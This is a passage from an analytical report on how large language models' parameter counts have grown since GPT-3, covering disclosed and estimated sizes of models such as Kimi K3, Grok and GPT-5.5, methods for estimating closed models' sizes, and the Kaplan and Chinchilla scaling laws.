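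| M6-10T | October 2021 | 10 trillion | 0.28 | −23% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 4.2 | +150% | 9 months |

The largest disclosed parameter count has doubled every 18 months on average in the six years since GPT-3, but the growth was uneven. Wu Dao 2.0, released a year after GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters, and growing by a further factor of 1.6 took another five years. The growth rate measured from Megatron-Turing NLG is hard to interpret because it compares a dense model with a sparse one.

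The only source for Wu Dao 2.0's size is its developer. Starting from Switch-C, which doesn't have this problem, gives nearly the same growth rate, 11% a year instead of 10%.

Counting M6-10T changes the result much more. It would have held the record since October 2021, as Kimi K3 has little more than a quarter as many parameters. It is reasonable to leave M6-10T out because Alibaba trained it only briefly, to test a method, but anyone who claims that the largest model has grown since 2021 is implicitly excluding it.

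The growth behind the 10% average was also uneven. Among models that their developers finished and released or put into service, the largest documented parameter count barely changed between Switch-C and the spring of 2026, then rose by three quarters within three months. DeepSeek-V3 had fewer than half as many parameters as Switch-C, so much of the growth since DeepSeek-V3, at a factor of 2.5 per year, only brought models back to Switch-C's size. In the rest of 2026, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the new models from Mistral and Amazon raised the maximum further.

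Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of growth rate. Kimi K3 has about 3% of the 100 trillion parameters that Jensen Huang's slide projected for 2023. The largest model would reach 100 trillion around mid-2030 at the pace since DeepSeek-V3, but not until about 2065 at the average pace since Wu Dao 2.0.

All of these rates are far below the 0.9 OOMs a year that people could have projected from growth up to 2021. At that rate, 5.1 years of growth would add 4.6 OOMs, a factor of about 40,000. Starting from Wu Dao 2.0, that gives 7 × 10¹⁶ parameters by July 2026, about 25,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Storing them at 16 bits each would take about 1.8 million chips with 80 GB of memory each. Starting from GPT-3 gives a similar number, 6 × 10¹⁶, so the gap doesn't depend on Wu Dao 2.0's unconfirmed size.

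### Dense models and active parameters

Among dense models, growth practically ended in 2022. PaLM was 2% larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, and no developer has disclosed a larger dense model since. The largest disclosed dense model therefore grew by an average of 0.4% a year from October 2021 to October 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, released more than two years after PaLM, was a quarter smaller. By April 2026 Mistral's flagship was Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had.

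The largest disclosed active parameter count is still PaLM's 540 billion, because PaLM was dense and used all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3, which has the largest disclosed total in 2026, uses 104 billion. That is less than a fifth as many as PaLM and about 60% as many as GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020.

Kimi K3 also has only 8% more active parameters than GLaM, a sparse model from December 2021 that had 96.6 billion. That is growth of less than 2% a year. Total parameters more than doubled between the two models, from 1.2 to 2.8 trillion.

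Kimi K3 has about 70 times as many active parameters as Switch-C, which had about 1.5 billion. That growth is equivalent to doubling every 11 months. Both models have totals in the trillions, but Kimi K3 does far more arithmetic per token. From Moonshot's Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the total grew 2.8-fold in a year and the active count grew 3.25-fold.

Combining the two counts into an effective size doesn't settle the matter. The square root rule gives

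√(2,800 billion × 104 billion) ≈ 540 billion

for Kimi K3, which happens to be exactly PaLM's size. Clark and colleagues' formula gives at most about 180 billion, close to GPT-3's, however many experts the model has. Neither result is precise, but both suggest that Kimi K3 is no larger, in the sense of an equivalent dense model, than the biggest dense models of 2022.

### Omdia's estimate of 5% a year

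The market research firm Omdia estimates an even lower growth rate. Its *AI Model Trends Spring 2026* puts parameter growth in frontier models at around 5% a year since 2021, after a more than 100-fold increase between 2019 and 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). Omdia's announcement also says that small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters are replacing those with around 100 million.

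Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported Omdia's finding on 27 April 2026, so Omdia can't have included Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8. DeepSeek had published its preview of V4 Pro only three days earlier.

The announcement doesn't list the models, define "frontier" or specify whether Omdia counted total or active parameters. At 5% a year, Wu Dao 2.0's total would have grown to about 2.2 trillion by the spring of 2026, but no developer had disclosed a finished model of that size. At the same rate, Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion would have grown to about 660 billion, close to DeepSeek-V3's total, but several models had passed a trillion by then. Omdia may have averaged over many models or included estimates for undisclosed ones.

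The figure for 2019 to 2021 doesn't show which models were compared either. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Wu Dao 2.0 had about 160 times as many as T5, so either pair would fit "more than a factor of 100". The 5% is a second estimate suggesting that growth has been slow, but readers can't check it without the method.

Alexander Harrowell, the Omdia analyst behind the research, notes that past slowdowns in model growth typically came with "AI winters", periods such as the 1980s when progress and funding dried up. That isn't happening now, and he attributes much of the current slowdown to agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search engines or other programs. A model that can look up a fact or run a calculation has less need to store the answer in its parameters. The tools mostly run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which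 cost less than the GPUs that run the model. Harrowell expects data centres to move towards one CPU for every GPU as a result.

Tool use can't explain why dense models stopped growing in 2022, because tool-using agents were still mostly experiments then. Total parameter counts rose again as agents became common in 2025 and 2026. The NDTV report on Kimi K3 gives demand for autonomous systems as a reason for the race towards trillion-parameter models, and Amazon designed Ergo for long tasks with many steps. Tools may well let a developer use a smaller model than it would otherwise need, but they didn't end the growth.

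Harrowell had mentioned other causes in August 2025, in a chip-market forecast from Omdia. He said that a move towards smaller, specialised models, better selection of training data and improvements in model design were slowing demand for AI computing. He was explaining chip sales rather than parameter counts, but those causes fit the years after 2021 better, because developers could benefit from them before agents were in wide use.

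### Elon Musk's figures for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, now operates as SpaceXAI. Musk often posts parameter counts for its Grok models on the social network X. His figures are more reliable than rumours because he runs the developer, but he rarely documents them, and outsiders can't inspect the recent models. The figures appear to be total parameter counts.

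| Model | Parameters, according to Musk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Released in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.5 trillion | Released in August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Released in September 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | Still in training on 10 November 2026 |
| Grok 5 | about 6 trillion | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 |

The earliest of these models finished its main training in June. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that it had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times the roughly 500 billion of the Grok model then in service. The 500 billion figure is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement in late 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a 3-trillion-parameter model. Perhaps xAI had replaced a large model with a smaller one that was cheaper to run, or perhaps one of the numbers is wrong. If the 3 trillion figure is right, Grok 3, released in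 February 2025, was larger than Kimi K3.

iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en 10 días* reports that Grok 4.6 kept the 1.5-trillion-parameter base of Grok 4.5. Musk had originally said the larger successor would have 2 trillion parameters, and it became Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion. He expected it to run slightly slower than Grok 4.6 but need fewer tokens to answer, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

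On 14 September, 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported that Musk had put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion parameters. He said its initial training would end that week, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Eight weeks later, the reinforcement learning was still under way. Musk called the model "not yet incredible" and conceded that it was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported.

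In April 2026, Musk had also said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. The 6 trillion figure matches his earlier target for Grok 5, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In August he told investors that Grok 5 would come out before the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post for the AI vendor CometAPI. SpaceXAI had not published a model card or an active parameter count for it. On 10 November, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", which would be January or February 2027.

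In the summer of 2026, the technology website Noqta wrote that later variants of Grok 5 were "reportedly targeting" 10 trillion parameters, but it gave no date for them. Nobody seems to have reported since then that SpaceXAI finished or abandoned the training run.

If Grok 5 comes out in January 2027 with 6 trillion parameters, the average annual growth since Wu Dao 2.0 will rise from 10% to roughly 25%. A model with 10 trillion parameters would only match the size of Alibaba's M6-10T from October 2021, though it would presumably have far more training.

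## How large are the models whose developers do not say?

Musk is unusual among the heads of the leading American AI companies in giving parameter counts. GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI withheld, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. Google disclosed PaLM's size in 2022, but did not disclose the size of PaLM 2 a year later or of the main Gemini models. Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter model in its early research papers but has never given a size for its commercial Claude models.

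Developers probably withhold parameter counts mainly because of competition. With a parameter count and a price list, a rival could make a good guess at what a model costs to run. Sam Altman also played down the importance of parameter counts in April 2023, when he compared the race to increase them to the chip industry's old race for higher clock speeds, which turned out to be a dead end.

The usual figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion total parameters, comes from leaks. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. A month later the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis described a sparse model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and another 55 billion that all tokens share, which adds up to 1.83 trillion. Each token goes to two experts, so about 280 billion parameters would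 be active. OpenAI has confirmed neither account. The totals are close, but both accounts could easily have come from the same source, so the 1.8 trillion figure is still a rumour.

For other closed models, there is often no leaked figure. Outsiders have tried to estimate their sizes from what they cost to run and how many obscure facts they can reproduce.

### Estimating size from price and speed

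To generate a token, chips must read a model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a larger model needs more time or more chips. A provider can generate tokens faster by spreading the model over more chips and letting fewer customers share them, but each token then costs more. For a model of a given size, each speed therefore has a minimum cost per token, so a company's prices and speeds limit how large its model can be.

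Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to the best models of late 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, started from these figures for short requests:

| Model | Output speed per user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 tokens a second | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 tokens a second | $10 |
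| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 tokens a second | $15 |

Erdil assumed that using one of Nvidia's H200 chips costs $3 an hour. At GPT-4o's price, a chip has to generate 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, to earn that back. He then used an internal Epoch model to calculate how cheaply H200s could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it at different speeds. GPT-4o's price and speed matched a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Taking GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, he estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion in total. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2, so the range is roughly 100 to 400 billion.

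Erdil's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, around 400 billion parameters, is more of a guess. He thought that with a very well optimised setup, Anthropic might have been able to run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money, so the argument for a smaller model is mostly that Anthropic probably charged well above cost. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens.

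Nobody outside the companies knows their profit margins, and a wrong guess about them would change both estimates. Erdil also assumed that GPT-4o uses the same share of its parameters for each token as GPT-4. If it uses a smaller share, or runs on better software, OpenAI could run a larger model at the same cost.

Open-weight models made Erdil's conclusion more plausible. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks, so a good model no longer had to be huge. Erdil also thought developers had strong reasons to make their models smaller, above all the cost of serving many more users. However, this evidence doesn't show how small GPT-4o was.

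### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many unconnected facts they know. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a university was founded. If that year could be any of about 500, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter. A model that knows a great many of these facts must therefore have some minimum number of parameters, regardless of its hardware or price.

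Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions. He took 557 from the public database Wikidata, and another 345 are about the work of individual computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote 401, and nearly all of these were easy, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. The rest were supplementary, and Li wrote some of them himself.

He then sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. He dropped any question that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong.

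| Tier | Smallest model that answers correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | The composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | The first year of the journal Cancer |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine |
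| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None of the six | The country where Tadekho Hill is |

A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. In the revised version of the study, Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

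N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). For sparse models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41), so the estimates are of total size.

To estimate a closed model's size, one solves the formula for N. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly:

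log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67

which gives about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Because size enters as a logarithm, small differences in accuracy matter a lot. One percentage point changes the estimate by about 16%, and ten points change it more than fourfold.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn, refitting the line to the others and predicting the omitted model's size. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

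| Model | Accuracy | Estimated total parameters | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

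Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of his main list of estimates because he used Gemini 3.1 Pro to define the sixth tier. That model therefore automatically scores well on the tier, and the other Gemini 3 models seem to benefit too. An appendix puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 7.3 trillion parameters, but mainly to show how much the estimate depends on the scoring. Other scoring choices give estimates from 4.1 to 34.5 trillion.

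Other sources give sizes for a few of these models. Musk put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, one and a half times Li's estimate for Grok 4. Li puts the later Grok 4.20 at 689 billion, close to the roughly 500 billion that the press reported for the Grok model in service in June 2026, so xAI may really have switched to a smaller model. Alibaba says that Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters, whereas Li estimates 606 billion. All three outside figures fall within Li's bands, but the bands are so wide that this is only weak support for his estimates.

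### How much the estimates depend on scoring

Li's first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on social media. Two users of the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), then reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. A wrong answer in that version lost as many points as a right one gained, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. Li's code counted such scores as zero, although his paper said it didn't. This raised small models' scores and flattened the line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a larger model, so the size estimates for the best models went up.

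The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400, many of them because several researchers share a name. When they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't think 1.5 trillion was right either. They took the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, though they thought the basic idea was sound.

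Li accepted the criticism. He replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. He had chosen the scoring that best fitted the open-weight models, but other reasonable choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models.

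In the revised version, wrong answers score zero, which removes the first problem and leaves less room for choosing a convenient result. A different penalty would still change the numbers. Among the alternatives in Li's revised paper that fit the open-weight models at least as well, estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 3.0 to 4.9 trillion parameters. That range is much narrower than before, but it reflects only the choice of scoring, and the study is still mostly the work of one person and his AI tools.

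Some open-weight models show how far off an individual estimate can be. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its score implies 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't. Li also left some open-weight models out of the fit because refusals or later training had distorted their scores. Outsiders can't always tell whether a closed model's score is distorted in the same way.

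The estimates for the largest models are extrapolations. The only models in the fit with a trillion parameters or more were DeepSeek V4 Pro and several versions of Kimi K2, which have barely a trillion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, both with well over 2 trillion, came out after the models that Li tested. Testing them would show whether the line still holds at that size.

Refusals are a more systematic problem. Under the revised scoring, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, so a model that often refuses looks smaller than one that guesses and is sometimes right. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 51.1% overall, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored 72.6%. Taken at face value, the scores of Anthropic's Opus models without reasoning imply that they grew from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to about 1.3 trillion in 4.6, then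 shrank to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. A heavy penalty for wrong answers raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

The method may also become less accurate. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post pointed out that developers have little commercial reason to teach their models obscure facts. If they stop doing so, a large model could fail the hard questions even though it has ample capacity to store the answers.

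### GPT-4 and GPT-4o compared

Li's revised paper lists scores of 68.6% for GPT-4 and 65.4% for GPT-4o but doesn't estimate their sizes. Putting the scores into his formula gives estimates that can be roughly compared with Erdil's.

| Basis | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 as a multiple of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak for GPT-4, price and speed for GPT-4o | 1.8 trillion | 200 billion | 9 |
| Factual recall | 620 billion | 390 billion | 1.6 |

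The estimates for individual models are compatible. Within a factor of 3.2 in either direction, the estimate for GPT-4 based on factual recall ranges from about 190 billion to 2 trillion parameters, which just includes the leaked figure. The range for GPT-4o is about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, which covers most of Erdil's range.

Both approaches suggest that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but they differ on how much smaller. If GPT-4 had nine times as many parameters, Li's line would predict a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two models. The actual gap was only 3.2 points, which suggests a much smaller reduction.

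A sparser GPT-4o would explain part of the difference. Running costs depend heavily on active parameters, while factual recall seems to depend more on the total. A model with 400 billion total parameters that used only a few of them for each token could be cheap to run and still recall many facts. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that the evidence for counting total parameters is weaker than it looks. The sparse models in Li's first version had similar active counts, mostly 10 to 40 billion, so active size could hardly predict anything. The typical error was only 13% larger with active parameters than with total ones.

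GPT-4 may also have stored fewer facts than its parameters could hold. Li's reasoning gives only a minimum size, and a model trained on too little text could be far larger. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 72.2% was higher than GPT-4's and implies about a trillion parameters. Yet OpenAI charged half as much for it, which suggests it was the smaller model. These scores evidently depend on training data and later updates as well as size.

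The estimates for Claude also disagree. Li doesn't list Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 72.6% implies about 1.1 trillion parameters, nearly three times Erdil's guess for 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic may have enlarged the model between the two versions, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

### Erdil's forecasts

In December 2024, Erdil expected next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, to be larger than current ones and to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size. He gave about an 80% probability that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% probability that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

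The first forecast probably came true, but nobody can confirm it unless developers disclose their models' sizes. Li's central estimates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are all at or above 2 trillion parameters, more than the leaked 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, though the range around each estimate extends far below 1.8 trillion. In a fairer comparison, on the same test, all three scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which suggests that they store more information. Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4 is also higher than GPT-4's leaked size. Claude Opus 4 scored below GPT-4, but its score is weak evidence of its size because that generation of Claude models refused so often.

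It is too early to judge the other forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the three years end around August 2028. By Li's estimates, GPT-5.5 is 2.3 times as large as GPT-5. A model ten times as large as GPT-5 would have about 20 trillion parameters, twice the largest size Musk has mentioned for a model in training.

Erdil expected slow growth because very large models are expensive to run. He calculated that the hardware of 2024 could run a model with around 100 trillion parameters, the size once rumoured for GPT-4. But the model would produce only 10 to 20 tokens a second and cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, which he thought was getting close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning.

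Closed models seem to have grown faster than the largest disclosed models. Growth from the leaked 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 in March 2023 to Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 averages about 36% a year. Estimating both sizes from factual recall gives about 90% a year, because that method gives a smaller size for GPT-4. Both rates are well above the 10% a year for the largest disclosed total since Wu Dao 2.0 and far below the tenfold annual growth of the years up to 2021. But there may have been no growth at all, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 starts at 1.5 trillion, below the leaked figure for GPT-4.

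### The 10-trillion rumour about Claude Mythos

In March 2026 a report spread that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traces the claim to an article on the website Geeky Gadgets and notes that no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic supports it.

There is better evidence that Mythos is large, but it doesn't include a number. Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, and drafts of a blog post about the model later appeared online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the drafts described Mythos as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" and very expensive to run. Anthropic told Fortune that these were early drafts of material it was considering for publication.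 A company's own draft is a much better source than an unsourced article, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Opus either, so the comparison doesn't show how large Mythos is.

Anthropic later released the model as Claude Mythos 5, together with Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count of both as undisclosed. If Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion applies to both. The rumoured 10 trillion is near the top of the estimate's 90% band, which ends at 11.2 trillion. Penalising wrong answers raises the central estimate to between 4.3 and 5.8 trillion, still well below 10 trillion. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, five times GPT-4o's price in late 2024. That suggests a larger model, but without knowing Anthropic's chips and profit margin, one can't tell from the price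 whether it has 3 trillion parameters or 10 trillion.

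## Why did training budgets shift from parameters to data?

Dense models stopped growing in 2022. In March of that year, DeepMind published evidence that the largest were several times too big for the compute used to train them. Developers could have built better models for the same money by making them smaller and training them on more text. OpenAI had earlier advised developers to prioritize increasing model size over adding training data.

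Both companies were trying to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training data. Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest prediction error.

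### OpenAI's law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Their measure of prediction error, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token. They fitted one formula for each of the three things that can limit a model, assuming that the other two don't get in the way:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

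L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always lowers the error by the same percentage. For example, doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%, and increasing them tenfold lowers it by 16%. The trend for parameters held over six orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

At first sight the formulas favour data, because tenfold more data lowers the error by 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out this apparent contradiction with OpenAI's advice, and explains it by the fact that larger models learn more from each token. The formulas for N and D also assume an unlimited supply of the other, so they can't show how to divide a fixed budget. For that, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, in which S is the number of training steps and N_c and S_c are constants:

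L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

Doubling the steps cuts the second term by 41%, while doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5%. The second term therefore becomes small quite early in training. After that, nearly all the remaining error comes from the model's limited size, and compute is better spent on a bigger model than on more steps.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that developers should stop training when the error is still about 10% above the level that endless training would reach. Compared with stopping at 2%, which they considered more typical, stopping at 10% takes 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same error.

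The best split then follows two more power laws (∝ means "grows in proportion to"):

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". By its estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's larger Gopher all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 270 billion.

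Some developers increased parameter counts by more than the scaling law implied they should. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Under the law, that increase called for roughly twice the parameters and 30% more tokens, but Microsoft and Nvidia tripled the parameters and used 10% fewer tokens.

The OpenAI paper also hinted that the law couldn't hold for long. A growing model needs more text to avoid overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this requires data to grow with compute as C^0.54, twice the exponent they recommended. If data grew only at the recommended rate, their compute formula would eventually predict a lower error than that much data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days,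 give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was already within that margin.

### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 training runs. Their models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

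- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and looked up which run had the lowest error at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the error for each budget forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size.
- They fitted a single formula for the error to all the final results.

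| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods suggest that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

### Where the equal split comes from

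The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited training. The constants A, B, α and β come from the data.

Since D = C/(6N), the error for a fixed budget depends only on N:

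L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Making the model larger shrinks the size term but leaves fewer tokens, so the data term grows. The error is lowest where a small increase in N lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The number of tokens grows as compute raised to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so the ratio between them stays the same.

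This also shows why OpenAI's advice was so different. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the exponents are 0.077 for model size and 0.76 for training steps. If every step processes the same number of tokens, the best size grows as compute raised to the power 0.76/(0.077 + 0.76) = 0.91. They measured a similar exponent, 0.88, before adjusting for the number of tokens per step, which lowered it to 0.73.

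### The corrected constants and the 20-token rule

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a DeepMind chart, then refitted the formula.

| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
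| Corrected | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

One clue was DeepMind's narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. The DeepMind team later confirmed the cause. They had averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that their program stopped searching for the best fit too early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

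The correction matters because the published constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of DeepMind's own large model, while the other two methods recommend about 20. With the corrected constants, all three agree. For Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives

N = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion parameters

D = 9.6 × 10²² / (72 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens

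or about 18 tokens per parameter. The training-curve method gives 20 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and 21 for one with a trillion. This is where the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter isn't a universal constant, though. The corrected exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so the best ratio could rise or fall slowly with compute. The best ratio also seems to depend on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that researchers at DeepSeek found fewer tokens per parameter to be optimal for higher-quality data. Porian and colleagues report that another team found its models did best with more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla law prescribes, and that the team credited improvements in model design.

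### Chinchilla against Gopher

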